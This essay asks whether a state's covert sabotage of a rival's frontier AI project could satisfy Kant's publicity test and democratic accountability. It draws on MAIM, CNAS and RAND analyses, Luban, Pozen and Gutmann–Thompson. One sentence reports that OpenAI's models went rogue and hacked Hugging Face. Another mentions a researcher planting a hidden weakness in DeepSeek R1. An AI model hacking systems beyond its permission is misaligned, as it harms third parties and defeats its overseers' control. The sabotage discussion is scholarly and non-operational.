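# Covert Sabotage of Foreign AI Projects and the Requirement of Public Justification

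## What covert sabotage of an AI project is, and what is asked of it

Covert sabotage of an AI project is deliberate damage by one state to another state's effort to build advanced artificial intelligence, done so that the attacker stays hidden or can deny its part. Some strategists expect governments to turn to it as AI systems become more powerful. A government that believes a rival's next system will bring a decisive military advantage, or that nobody will be able to control the system, may prefer to sabotage it before it is finished. Such sabotage is coercive because the attacker overrides the other state's decision about what to build. A tradition in political philosophy going back to Immanuel Kant holds that coercion is wrong if the coercer could not openly state the principle behind it. Theories of accountability add that those who coerce others must give them reasons they can examine.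 Covert sabotage is a hard case for both views because an attacker who hides the attack gives nobody any reasons.

### What a rival can interfere with

A frontier AI project is an effort to build AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones yet built. It needs very large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories in the world can make, and data centers that use a lot of electricity to run them. It also needs data to train the model, and specialized researchers and engineers who may number only in the hundreds.

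All of this goes into the training run, the long computation that produces an AI model from data. Thousands of chips work in sync for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at a time. Runs also go wrong without sabotage. Chips fail, software has errors, and sometimes a model turns out worse than its makers hoped. An engineer looking at a failed run therefore has many innocent explanations to consider before suspecting sabotage.

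Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a 2025 proposal for states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by threatening to sabotage such projects. The proposed means of interference increase in severity. The mildest is espionage, in which spies steal designs or learn how far a rival has got, but the project carries on. Next is covert sabotage, which degrades the project while the attacker stays hidden. In an overt cyberattack, the attacker openly disables computers. The most severe is physical attack, up to strikes on data centers.

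People use the word "sabotage" for everything from arson to office obstruction. Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, define it as "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". By friction they mean the ordinary troubles of any organization, such as technical faults and quarrels at work, which a saboteur makes worse. A saboteur wants an effect, whereas a spy has reason to leave the target's machines running in order to stay hidden and keep collecting information. Sabotage also differs from subversion, which manipulates people or institutions into doing what the subverter wants rather than just making them work less well.

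Their definition leaves open how violent the act is and whether anyone admits to it. This is useful because more severe sabotage is not always less secret, and saboteurs can use explosives and still hide their role. As Rovner and colleagues recount, Israel reportedly planted explosives in the 1970s on a reactor core bound for Iraq while it sat in a French port, and in 2021 it chose explosives over a cyberattack to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A victim who finds an intruder in a computer system may also be unable to tell spying from sabotage, because both begin with a quiet break-in and what spies learn about a target's weak points helps saboteurs later.

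### State A, State B and the kinds of secrecy

Suppose two rival states are at peace. The leaders of State A believe that State B's frontier AI project will soon be dangerous, so they secretly sabotage one of its training runs. The attack injures nobody and delays the project by four months. State A says nothing about it to State B, its own citizens or anyone else.

State A has, by its own estimate, acted before the danger exists. Its sabotage is therefore preventive coercion, which is force or interference meant to stop a danger that is neither present nor imminent. State A may also be mistaken about the danger. Under MAIM, the United States and China would each need to know enough about the other's work to tell when to intervene, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats this requirement as the proposal's critical weakness. Much of the relevant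 evidence is software and engineers' knowledge, which satellites cannot photograph. The case leaves open whether State A's fears are correct, because the demand for public reasons, if it applies at all, applies before anyone can be sure.

By staying silent, State A can hide the attack, its responsibility for it or its reasons. In a clandestine operation, State A tries to hide that an attack happened at all, so that State B's engineers blame a failed run on a faulty component. Complete concealment is harder for a saboteur than for a spy because, according to Rovner and colleagues, the intrusion is secret but the damage is visible. State A has to hope that State B will mistake the damage for an accident. People also mistake accidents for sabotage. After a train derailment killed 151 people in India in 2016, the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan, but forensic reports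 later ruled out explosives as the cause of the broken track.

In a covert operation, the sponsor intends to stay hidden or unacknowledged, even if others see the effects. State B's engineers have now found signs of an intruder, so they know that somebody attacked them, but they cannot establish who was behind it.

A deniable operation is one that State A arranges so that it can deny its part, whether or not anybody believes the denial. Many covert operations are deniable in this sense. Rovner and colleagues describe saboteurs who want the victim to work out who did it, because discovery shows their reach, but who avoid the diplomatic consequences of admitting it. They also warn against reading too much intent into exposure, since many exposed operations were simply careless.

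An open secret is an operation widely attributed to a state that neither confirms nor explains it. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has formally acknowledged it. If State A's attack became an open secret, State B and the newspapers would know what happened and have a good idea who did it, but they would not know State A's reasons. Exposure by others is a poor substitute for an explanation because State B and the newspapers could only guess at the evidence behind the decision. They would have no official statement of that evidence to test and no official obliged to answer questions about it.

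An operation can pass from one of these kinds to another as evidence comes out, and the victim can affect how quickly this happens. Rovner and colleagues note that a state which has identified its attacker may withhold the accusation, either to rebuild its defenses quietly or to avoid public pressure to retaliate. If State B did this, third countries and the public in both states would hear nothing about the sabotage from either government.

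### How near the question is

Analysts already discuss such attacks in print. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discusses them in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, generally means AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and considers how this would affect the rivalry between the United States and China.

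Two of Stokes's nine recommendations to American policymakers concern interference. One is to hold an exercise exploring at what point, and by what means, Washington might act to keep China from reaching AGI. The other is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Stealing it would be espionage, and recommending an exercise to help officials think through intervention falls short of recommending an attack. Stokes also recommends diplomatic channels with allies and with China, and a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. Better tracking would be useful because, as he concedes, AGI's emergence might be neither a single event nor something outsiders could observe. He also argues that a state that built AGI would not automatically dominate the other, since it would still have to turn the technology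 into wealth and power. Both points make State A's position harder, because its leaders would have to judge how close State B is to AGI and how much harm would follow if State B succeeded.

Stokes also writes that a "laggard state" could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He suggests in the same passage that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". If he is right, a government that wants to stop a rival without starting a war has a reason to choose cyberattacks over bombing.

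*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, gives a similar picture more formally by modeling the race between the United States and China as a game. It begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma that the two sides play once. In that game, each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. Root finds that mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. This result depends on assumed payoffs and a single round of play, whereas real governments interact repeatedly. It still shows that sabotage can result from how each side ranks the outcomes, without any special malice.

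As of early December 2026, no government has admitted to sabotaging another country's frontier AI project, and no public investigation has established a case. The public record mostly concerns spying. In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the efforts of OpenAI and Anthropic to protect themselves from foreign spies. Other attacks partly resemble the case of State A. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but openly, during a war, and the targets were commercial cloud facilities. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone and for no government, planted a hidden weakness in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that a break-in at Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology,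 was carried out by OpenAI's own models.

It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of a confirmed case should be. A successful covert operation would leave no public record beyond a failed run, and companies seldom announce those. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore some evidence against a large, clumsy campaign of sabotage, but very weak evidence against a small, careful one.

One documented case of secret foreign action concerns AI, though it falls outside the definition of sabotage. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, that the company had banned. Users in the first cluster produced social media comments and images claiming that new data centers were raising electricity prices for ordinary families. Users in the second criticized American tariffs as attempts to dominate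 technological competition, and told the model to leave Xi Jinping out of the output and include only Donald Trump. OpenAI connected the second cluster to a network of probably fake accounts, which were also likely spreading a false story that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity. OpenAI made the attribution itself and calls it "likely"; it also has a commercial interest in data centers and was itself a target. If its account is accurate, this was interference, but closer to subversion than to sabotage, because the operators were trying to change what Americans thought about AI policy and damaged no chip, model or training run. The episode resembles State A's attack in that the operators hid, in OpenAI's words, "who they were and what motivated them".

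### What the publicity condition asks

The publicity condition requires those who coerce others to act on principles they could state, or do state, in public. Kant's version is that an action affecting the rights of others is wrong if its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, is incompatible with being made public. This is hypothetical publicity, which requires only that State A could announce its maxim. Actual publicity is stricter and requires State A to disclose its decision and its reasons. Covert sabotage could therefore meet the first requirement and fail the second. Accountability further requires that some people can hold State A to standards, get the information they need to judge it, and impose consequences. All of these demands are separate from whether State A judged the danger correctly. A mob that hangs a guilty man has identified the right culprit but still had no right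 to hang him. The mob lacks what philosophers call legitimacy, the standing to decide and enforce. Legitimacy is independent of whether the decision is right, so even if State A were entirely right about State B's project, State B could still ask what entitled State A to settle the matter alone and in secret.

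## Kant's publicity test and his ruling on attacking a rising power

Kant set out his publicity test in the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, his 1795 essay on how states might end war. In one of his test cases, which is close to State A's, weaker states fear a growing neighbor and want to attack it before it has harmed them. Kant ruled that they may not, because announcing such a policy would bring on the danger sooner. His argument is only a few lines long, and philosophers still disagree about whether it works.

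### The steps of the test

Kant's wider subject in the appendices is the conflict between politics and morality. In the first appendix, he describes a politician who shapes his morals to suit his interests and follows three maxims: act first and justify it later, deny what you have done, and divide your opponents to defeat them. Beade (2021), in *La publicidad como criterio de justicia*, discusses all three and points out that none of them works once its user admits to it. The second maxim comes close to a policy of deniable operations. Kant also gives the excuse for it, that a ruler who does not strike first can count on the other side to do so.

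In the second appendix Kant builds a general test. He sets aside the particular content of public law, such as the actual relations between citizens or between states, and argues that all claims of right have one thing in common, which is that their makers must be able to state them publicly. He argues that justice can only be conceived as something publicly known, and that rights come only from justice. He concludes that an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its maxim "is not consistent with publicity".

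A maxim can show this inconsistency in two ways. The agent may be unable to disclose it without defeating his own purpose, or unable to admit to it without arousing everyone's opposition. Kant means opposition that is necessary and universal, and that anyone could foresee by reasoning alone. He infers from this opposition that the maxim is unjust, because he thinks only "the injustice with which the maxim threatens everyone" could turn everybody against it in this way.

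Kant offers no proof of this principle and compares it to an axiom. He also calls it "only negative", meaning that any maxim that fails the test is unjust, but a maxim may pass and still be unjust for some other reason.

In a series of blog posts that includes *The Affirmative Principle of Publicity* (2009), the Kant scholar Gary Banham finds two arguments in these pages. The first treats the need for secrecy as enough to show injustice. Banham doubts this, since armies use secret agents in combat. The second relies on universal opposition. State A's policy could fail the first test and pass the second if it depended on secrecy but many people would have approved of it.

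### The neighbor that grows too strong

Kant gives one example from domestic law, on rebellion, and three from the law between states. In the second interstate example, a neighboring power has become formidable through its acquisitions, and the states around it are anxious. Kant asks whether they may assume that, because it can oppress them, it will, and whether the weaker states have a right to unite and attack it before it has injured them.

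Kant imagines one of the weaker states announcing its maxim. The announcement "would produce the feared evil even more certainly and quickly", because the greater power would act first. An alliance would be little protection, since a strong opponent that knew how to divide its enemies could break it up. Because making the maxim public would defeat its purpose, Kant concludes that it is illegitimate.

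Kant rules against attacking first without deciding whether the neighbor is dangerous. His reasoning requires a neighbor that will attack if provoked, so the weaker states may have been right to be afraid. Their policy of attacking first still fails the publicity test because they could not admit to it.

Kant returns to the subject a page or two later and accuses politicians of borrowing three tricks from Jesuit moral reasoning. One is to word treaties so that they can later be read to one's own advantage. Another is probabilism, the doctrine that a person may act on an opinion with respectable support even if the opposite opinion is more likely to be true. Kant describes a political form of it in which governments attribute hostile intentions to others, or treat the mere probability of another state's possible superiority as a legal ground for destroying that state, even though it is at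 peace.

State A reasons in much this way. Its leaders think State B's project will probably succeed, and that success could make State B dominant. They also fear that nobody will be able to control the new system. This fear fits Kant's description less well, because an uncontrolled system could harm everyone even if State B had no hostile intentions. But State A's leaders would still be treating their own estimate as permission to interfere.

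The last trick is to call a wrong a trifle because it serves some greater good for the world. Kant's example is a large state annexing a small one. State A could similarly argue that its attack was a trifle, since it hurt nobody and set State B back only four months. Kant's answer in the annexation example applies here too: an injustice can be very great even when its object is small.

### What happens if State A announces its policy

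State A's maxim might be "When we judge that a rival's AI project will soon be dangerous, we will secretly sabotage it before the danger exists, and we will not explain ourselves." This policy affects State B's rights, so Kant's formula applies to it. To take the test, State A has to imagine that State B and everyone else know the maxim. It does not have to say which training run it will attack or how, although how much detail a maxim should include is disputed.

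The first sign of failure is that disclosure defeats the purpose. State A wants to prevent a dangerous system, so the result depends on how State B would respond to the announced policy. If State B stopped, or slowed down enough to satisfy State A, the announcement would achieve the purpose without any sabotage, and the maxim would pass this part of the test. Supporters of MAIM hope for this response, since a threat can deter only a rival that knows about it.

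State B might instead hide the project. It could split the training run among several sites, move the work to a military base, or tell fewer people about its progress. State A would then know less about a project it already found hard to observe. The announcement would have partly defeated the purpose by making sabotage more difficult, and it would also have made State A's later judgments about the danger less reliable.

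If State B hurried, the outcome would match Kant's prediction for the rising neighbor. Its engineers might skip safety tests to finish before the saboteurs arrived, and the dangerous system would exist sooner and be less safe. State B might also sabotage State A's projects first, which more closely resembles the greater power striking before its neighbors can.

Which of these State B would choose depends partly on how close its project is to success. If success is years away, it has time to bargain, but if success is weeks away, it has a strong reason to hurry. State A's maxim is to act when the danger is expected "soon", so it would tend to apply in the second case. State B would also gain little by giving in if it believed that State A would find a new reason to interfere with whatever it built next. Kant thought that anyone could apply his test easily and by reason alone, but here its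 result depends on a forecast of a foreign government's behavior, which requires evidence about whether announced threats restrain rivals.

The second sign of failure is everyone's opposition. On Beade's reading, Kant is asking whether a public of rational people could be expected to reject the maxim unanimously, and such people would reject any policy that violated their rights. State B would object to State A's maxim, while a country with no AI industry might be glad to see the leading projects delayed. Neither that country's approval nor the satisfaction of State B's enemies would count as support from a rational public. Its members would have a good reason to object, because the maxim lets each government decide alone, in secret, which foreign projects are dangerous, so any state with something valuable to protect could be the next target.

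But they might also have a reason to accept some interference if State B's project endangered them all. They would then object more to State A acting as the sole judge than to the project being stopped. A maxim that required several states to examine the evidence together before anyone acted would avoid much of that objection, though the fear of provoking State B would remain.

### Why should self-defeat show injustice?

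A policy can depend on secrecy without being unjust. Gosseries and Parr's *Publicity* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005, revised 2021) gives the example of a police operation against a local mafia, which would fail if the police announced the date because the mafiosi would hide. Nobody would conclude that the raid was unjust. The test can also let an unjust policy through. Kant argued that a large state could not announce a plan to annex a small one, because other states would unite against it or compete with it for the small state. Gosseries and Parr reply that a large state sometimes knows that nobody will intervene. It could then announce the annexation and carry it out, but the announcement would not make the annexation more just.

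Banham's 2009 posts respond to an earlier version of the entry, which Gosseries wrote alone. He calls the mafia example "somewhat artful" because it includes an exact date, while Kant's annexation example doesn't mention timing. The police could announce that raids were coming without naming the day, and the mafia might respond by committing fewer brazen crimes. This is a fair reply to that example, and State A could use it too, by announcing a policy of sabotage without a schedule. But it doesn't explain why a plan's failing once disclosed should ever be a sign that the plan is unjust, and Banham accepts that Gosseries is right to ask how the two are connected.

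Banham's answer on annexation is more ambitious and draws on Kant's general moral philosophy. Kant distinguished two ways a maxim can fail when everyone adopts it. Some maxims become impossible to act on. If everyone made false promises, nobody would believe a promise, so false promises would stop working. Other maxims remain possible, but a rational person could not want everyone to adopt them. Kant's example is a policy of never helping anybody. Banham thinks annexation belongs with the second kind. A strong state could announce the maxim and still succeed, but every state's existence would become more precarious because none would be guaranteed to survive.

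When applied to sabotage, this is harder for State A to answer than a forecast about State B. Every government could openly claim a right to sabotage dangerous projects, but State A would have to want that world, including foreign saboteurs in its own data centers whenever another government became afraid. State A cannot want this if it aims to stop State B so that it can finish first, though perhaps it could if it would rather that nobody built such systems.

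Scholars disagree, however, about whether publicity and universal adoption are the same test. Gosseries and Parr call the publicity test the political equivalent of the categorical imperative, Kant's rule that one should act only on maxims one could will as universal law. Beade rejects this, arguing that the categorical imperative covers all human action and concerns what an individual could want as a universal law, whereas the publicity test covers only actions that affect the rights of others and concerns what everyone would reject. The difference matters in practice for State A, which might be able to announce its policy without loss but be unwilling to let State B adopt it.

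Luban (1996), in *The Publicity Principle*, proposed a repair that Gosseries and Parr consider sound. On his account, a publicized maxim's failure is a sign of injustice only if the cause of the failure rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. The mafiosi who hide from the police have no justifiable ground for escaping arrest, so the failure of an announced raid does not show that the raid is unjust. Small states that unite against annexation do have a justifiable ground, protecting their independence, so their resistance counts against the state that wants to annex them. The repaired test also gives the right result for Kant's example about promises. If a state announced that it would break its treaties whenever its survival required, others would refuse to ally with it, with good reason.

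The case of the rising neighbor is less clear. The neighbor strikes first partly to defend itself against an announced attack, which is a justifiable ground, but it may also welcome an excuse to strike. Luban's condition is met if the ground is justifiable "at least in part", so Kant's verdict probably stands, though less certainly than in the cases of annexation and broken promises.

The repaired test requires a judgment about State B's conduct, which is the very thing in dispute. Suppose State B would respond to State A's announcement by hiding its project. If the project is lawful and State B only wants to keep intruders out of its computers, the failure of the announced policy is a sign that the policy is unjust. If State B hides the project because it is building a weapon to attack its neighbors, its evasion deserves no more respect than the mafia's. State A would decide which case applies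 in its own favor, and by keeping its policy secret it would prevent anyone else from checking that decision.

The police analogy is also weaker than it looks, because the police act under laws that apply to the mafiosi and can take them before a court. State A has no such authority over State B, and State B could just as confidently call State A the criminal.

### The advantage of strong states

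Kant admits that a ruler with overwhelming power can pass the test with policies that a weaker party would have to hide. In his example from domestic law, the people may not rebel even against a tyrant. They could not announce, when founding the state, that they would sometimes use force against its ruler, because he would then not be the ruler. But the ruler can openly threaten to execute the leaders of any rebellion, since his power is irresistible and publishing the threat therefore does not weaken it. Gosseries and Parr draw the awkward conclusion that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims pass the test.

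The same holds between states. If State A could destroy any data center in State B and faced no retaliation, it could publish its policy and lose nothing. A weaker State A with the same evidence and fears would have to keep its policy secret. The weaker state's policy would then show the first sign of failure and the stronger state's would not, even though both planned the same act for the same reason.

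Kant's own defense is that the test is only negative. He writes that a maxim is not just merely because it survives publicity, since "no one who has decidedly superior power needs to conceal his plans". A strong state therefore cannot claim that its openness proves it right. This removes the absurd result that power creates justice, but a weak state still fails the test with a maxim that a strong state could safely announce.

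AI races also differ in whether the attacker is weaker or stronger than its target. In Kant's case the attackers are falling behind, like the laggard state that sabotages the leader in the CNAS discussion. Banham observes that readers in this century are more used to the reverse, in which a large country calls a less powerful one a threat and claims a right to act early. A leading AI power that wanted to keep its lead would fit that description. It would have less need for concealment than the anxious neighbors in Kant's case, so it would be less likely to fail his test.

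### Does the test apply without a federation?

Everything Kant writes about the law between states is conditional on a lawful order that assigns rights to each party, because he holds that public law exists only within such an order. Between states, this order would be a free federation formed to keep the peace. Without it, states live in a state of nature, where there is no common authority and, in Kant's terms, only private law. He says the publicity test applies easily to disputes between states only if they have made a compact to preserve peace and not for conquest.

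In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant rules out attacking a neighbor whose power has grown alarmingly. In *The Science of Right*, published about two years later, he says that a less powerful country can be injured by a stronger neighbor's condition before that neighbor does anything, and that in the state of nature an attack "would be warrantable". He also allows a right of prevention against a state that is actively preparing its armaments. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Kant assumes a peace compact in the first book but not in the second.

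State A could try to invoke Kant's later permission. Governments today have the United Nations and many treaties, but no court with accepted authority to decide that a foreign AI project is too dangerous to continue. If that puts them in a state of nature, the permission might cover sabotage as well as war. But it is less useful than it looks, because State B would have it too and could attack first, treating State A's chips and saboteurs as a formidable increase in power. State A also could not claim to be enforcing the law, since a state of nature has no public law.

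Kant thought states should leave the state of nature. He held that all politics should aim at a federation, and that without this aim its clever arguments are only "folly and veiled injustice". A government that used the state of nature to excuse its sabotage would owe an explanation of what it was doing to leave it, and that would be hard to give while it was secretly attacking a rival.

### Whose reaction counts

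Kant's formula seems to concern an ideal public of rational people, but his examples concern real governments that defend themselves. Gosseries and Parr regard this mismatch as a flaw. Kant's ruling on attacking a rising neighbor depends entirely on self-defeat, the idea that announcing the maxim would defeat its purpose. Self-defeat has no clear meaning for an ideal public, which judges a maxim but does not respond by moving its computers or attacking first.

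Banham thinks they separate the two publics too sharply. In his view, real debates already contain the standards of an ideal public, and the participants would become such a public if they applied those standards consistently. This helps in analyzing State A's case, because State B would respond with both threats and arguments on learning of the policy. An ideal public would ignore the threats and consider the arguments, such as that State A had no right to decide alone.

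On the ideal reading, the test in *Perpetual Peace* is hypothetical, and an official can carry it out alone and in private. Novak (2025), in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations*, shows that scholars who want more open international institutions often cite Kant as a forerunner of modern transparency, and she argues that they misread him. She cites Davis, who concluded that Kant's principle permits "extreme degrees of secrecy and suppression in politics", because the only public with authority in it is imaginary. State A could therefore run the test in private, decide that its maxim passes, and still keep the maxim secret.

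Novak's main example is diplomacy. Negotiators hide their concessions because early disclosure would provoke protests and make the concessions impossible, so their secrecy appears to show both of Kant's signs of failure. Novak replies that the negotiator's real maxim, to make an acceptable concession in order to reach an agreement, could be stated publicly. State A might similarly describe its sabotage as a temporary secret kept for the sake of safety. But State B, unlike a party to negotiations, has agreed to nothing, and State A's policy never leads to a published result that the public can debate, as negotiations do. Novak herself warns that secrecy can conceal illegitimate concessions and notes that Kant separately condemned secret treaties as a cause of war.

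Zinkin (2016), however, argues in *Making the Ideal Real* that Kant's moral philosophy includes a duty not to keep one's maxims secret. She holds that people in a far from ideal world should respond to evil with openness, and she rejects the view that evil sometimes permits them to sidestep the moral law. If she is right, a dangerous rival gives State A more reason to be open. But her argument draws on Kant's ethics as a whole, and the formula in *Perpetual Peace* contains no such duty.

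A government can also publish a maxim that is not its real one. *Weapon of Mass Distraction* (Silvestrini, 2026) examines Kant's charge that the British government practised "mendacious publicity". The British believed that Parliament limited their king. According to Kant, the king controlled its members through his ministers and waged wars without asking the people, while occasional staged disagreements kept up the appearance of freedom. Silvestrini argues that this was worse than ordinary despotic secrecy, because people who think they already have a free constitution stop looking for one.

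Silvestrini also sees in these writings a shift from an experiment of pure reason to one that institutions carry out. A parliament can test the government's maxims in practice if it is able to refuse the government's demands, but a parliament that never refuses only helps to deceive the public. A published doctrine on AI sabotage would therefore prove little about State A unless its saboteurs followed it. A government that publicly condemned attacks on data centers while secretly ordering them would be further from Kant's standard than one that kept quiet.

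### Policies that need publicity

Near the end of the appendix, Kant adds a second, affirmative formula, which states that maxims that need publicity to achieve their purpose agree with both right and politics. He reasons that a policy that can succeed only if it is public must fit the public's general purpose, which is happiness, and must remove people's distrust. He postponed a fuller explanation and never gave it. Banham criticizes Gosseries for leaving this formula out and argues that the negative one cannot secure justice by itself, since a powerful state can announce an unjust policy without harming its plans.

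The affirmative formula is stricter because it requires a policy to depend on publicity, not just to be unharmed by it. Commentators disagree about how to apply the formula. Novak reports García-Marzá's view that it requires the real approval of a real public, which would make it a different kind of test from the negative formula. She also reports Wood's explanation that a policy needs publicity when it needs public support, which people give because the policy serves a purpose they share.

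MAIM's maxim of threatening to sabotage dangerous projects needs publicity to succeed, because deterrence works only if the rival knows about the threat. The same is true of a protection racket, whose victims pay only if they know what will happen otherwise. If needing publicity were enough to meet Kant's requirement, every threat would meet it. Kant's explanation of the requirement rules this out, because a threat succeeds through fear and usually increases distrust.

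A sabotage policy would come closer to passing Kant's test if its success depended on other states accepting it as a rule. For example, several governments, including State B's, might publicly agree that no AI project may pass a certain limit without inspection, and that the penalty for refusing is interference. The rule would cover State A's projects too, and the inspectors would publish enough of their evidence for others to judge it. Governments can only keep to a limit they know about, and they would only accept inspections if they believed their rivals were accepting them too, so the policy would need publicity for the reason Kant gives.

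State A's attack makes no use of publicity, and it works best if State B never learns that State A had set a limit.

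## Open policies and secret operations

State A could publish a limit on AI projects and announce that it will secretly sabotage any project that exceeds it. Its citizens would debate the policy before anyone acted on it, and only the individual attacks would stay secret. This is the strongest way to reconcile covert sabotage with public justification, because democracies already accept something similar in policing. The public knows that some detectives work undercover but doesn't expect the police to publish their names.

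### How much detail belongs in a maxim

The police can announce that they raid criminal gangs but not the date of a mafia raid, and a maxim could describe the same raid either way. Kant never said how much detail a maxim should include, and Gosseries and Parr, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat this as an open problem for his publicity test. Drawing on Luban, they observe that the more narrowly an agent words a maxim, the greater the risk that publishing it will defeat its purpose.

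The test would rule out harmless secrets, such as where an army stores its weapons in peacetime, if governments had to word their maxims very narrowly, but it would rule out very little if they could word them as broadly as they liked. Gosseries and Parr illustrate the problem with broad wording using another example from Luban. Suppose that judges aim to keep the peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people accept rulings more readily when they think them just. The judges could not announce this without spoiling the effect. They could, however, announce a vaguer rule, that officials may mislead people about which legitimate goal they are pursuing if this serves the goal better. The vaguer rule would pass the test, although the judges would be deceiving people just as before.

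State A's attack also fits both narrow and broad maxims. A narrow one is "We will spoil State B's training run this month by corrupting its data." If State A published this, State B would stop the run, check the data and start again. The maxim fails, but so would the maxim of any operation that relies on surprise, including one to free hostages. Its failure therefore doesn't show whether State A is acting justly.

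The maxim "We will use secret means against grave dangers" is very broad. State A could publish it without losing anything, since State B already assumes that every government with an intelligence service follows it. A rational public might also accept it, because few people want their government to ignore grave dangers. But the maxim covers both poisoning State B's engineers and delaying their work by four months, and a public that accepted it would not have considered either act.

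After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney made a public statement of roughly this breadth when he said on television that the government would have to "spend time in the shadows". *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) describes this as perhaps the closest the administration came to giving advance notice of its new detention, interrogation and surveillance programs. The programs included secret CIA prisons abroad, which the *Washington Post* revealed in late 2005, perhaps four years after the CIA set them up. Viewers could not have objected to the prisons when Cheney spoke, because he did not mention them.

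A maxim of intermediate breadth is "When we judge that a rival's AI project will soon be dangerous, we will secretly damage its training runs." Announcing it would give State B no date, target or method. State B's response would still determine whether the announcement defeated the maxim's purpose, and other states could still object to State A being the only judge of the danger. Unlike the warning about this month's run, this announcement would reveal what State A claims a right to do, so State B could dispute the claim as well as try to evade the attack.

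This intermediate level is the fair one, because a maxim should contain everything that the people it affects would need to object to it. State A may leave out details that would only help State B escape a particular attack, such as the date or the name of a bribed technician. It must include the danger that would prompt an attack, the kind of damage it is willing to do and who decides. The intermediate maxim is also closer to the one State A acts on, since its leaders set out to delay an AI project, not to fight grave dangers in general.

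Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, draws a similar line for police tactics. Some tactics are so new that any explanation would ruin them. He suggests that the police could keep such a tactic secret but disclose whether it deceives, manipulates or coerces people, and what grounds for suspicion allow them to use it. He thinks the public most needs these facts to judge whether the tactic is justified. Pozen would have governments disclose the types of secret activity they carry out, with the reasons, procedures and legal authority for them, but not the content of each operation. He admits that this line can be hard to draw.

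In State A's case, the difficult detail is the capability level at which a project counts as dangerous. If State A published this level, State B could stay just below it, as State A wants, but could also learn what to disguise. The maxim should still include the level, because otherwise nobody could tell whether State A had followed its own policy.

### Approving secrecy in advance

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson gave the best-known account of this arrangement in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). In one of their examples, a police department can say openly that it uses unmarked cars without saying where or when they will patrol. Under their criterion, which Sagar (2007) quotes in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding the details. Citizens must be able to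 judge the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards.

Thompson later called this idea "second-order publicity". In a sentence from "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) that Bruno quotes, he wrote that secrecy about a process or policy requires publicity about the decision to keep it secret. State A would meet this requirement if its citizens openly debated and approved a policy of secretly sabotaging certain AI projects.

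Judging the policy beforehand gives officials permission to act in secret, and reviewing it afterwards shows whether they stayed within that permission. Pozen describes the people deciding how much transparency to give up, officials acting in secret, and the people later evaluating the results. Citizens never consent to the particular act, since asking them about it would reveal it. He still regards officials as carrying out a democratic decision if they use this authority faithfully and submit to review.

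Luban gives a practical reason for actually holding the review. In a passage from *The Publicity Principle* that Gosseries and Parr quote, he suggests that officials are most likely to make policies that could withstand publicity if their policies are likely to face it. An official who applies Kant's test in private can be generous to himself, but he has reason to be stricter if he expects others to read the file in two years.

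State A might reply that even the policy has to stay secret. Keeping it secret would be deep secrecy, in which outsiders do not know there is anything to ask about. Pozen doubts that people can meaningfully consent to this. An official who believes the public would approve of a deep secret cannot test that belief without telling more people, which makes the secret less deep. Pozen argues that even a popular vote to allow deep secrets would not make them legitimate, because it would be like voting to give up the right to vote.

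He accepts that officials may sometimes have no feasible alternative, and offers some rules of thumb. Hiding a policy's existence is less objectionable if the officials have clear authority, there is a crisis, the aims are narrow and uncontroversial, and disclosure would be very damaging. They should also acknowledge what they did as fully and quickly as possible afterwards. State A could perhaps show that disclosure would be damaging. But it acts before any danger is imminent, its aim is highly controversial, and it intends never to acknowledge the attack.

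If State A published its policy, State B's engineers would at least know that sabotage was worth investigating when a run failed. State A's citizens could also object before any attack took place, though State B's citizens, who would bear the damage, would have no vote.

### Where the police analogy breaks down

When police in an unmarked car stop a driver, she knows it, so the secrecy ends for her. If she gets a ticket, she can contest it in court, where the police have to produce evidence. The department also keeps records of its patrols, so a journalist or a judge can later ask whether the officers targeted one neighborhood unfairly. The secrecy also ends for the drivers stopped in Bruno's example of sobriety checkpoints, where police look for drunk drivers. A police chief can explain that the department hides the checkpoints' times and locations, and every driver who reaches a checkpoint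 can see it.

State A keeps the attack secret after carrying it out. If State B never detects the attack, it blames a faulty component and has nothing to contest. If State B suspects sabotage, it still needs evidence before it can ask anyone a precise question. Pozen identifies the same difficulty with American lawsuits and requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people ask for government records, since both depend on people already knowing enough to describe what they want. He warns that such tools may even push officials toward deeper secrecy, because people can't use them to uncover a secret they don't suspect.

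State A's own citizens would not be much better off. They approved the policy, but if no attack ever becomes public, they cannot tell whether State A has attacked nobody, attacked once for a good reason, or attacked every foreign laboratory it disliked. So sabotage that State A never acknowledges cannot meet the requirement of later review, however thorough the debate beforehand.

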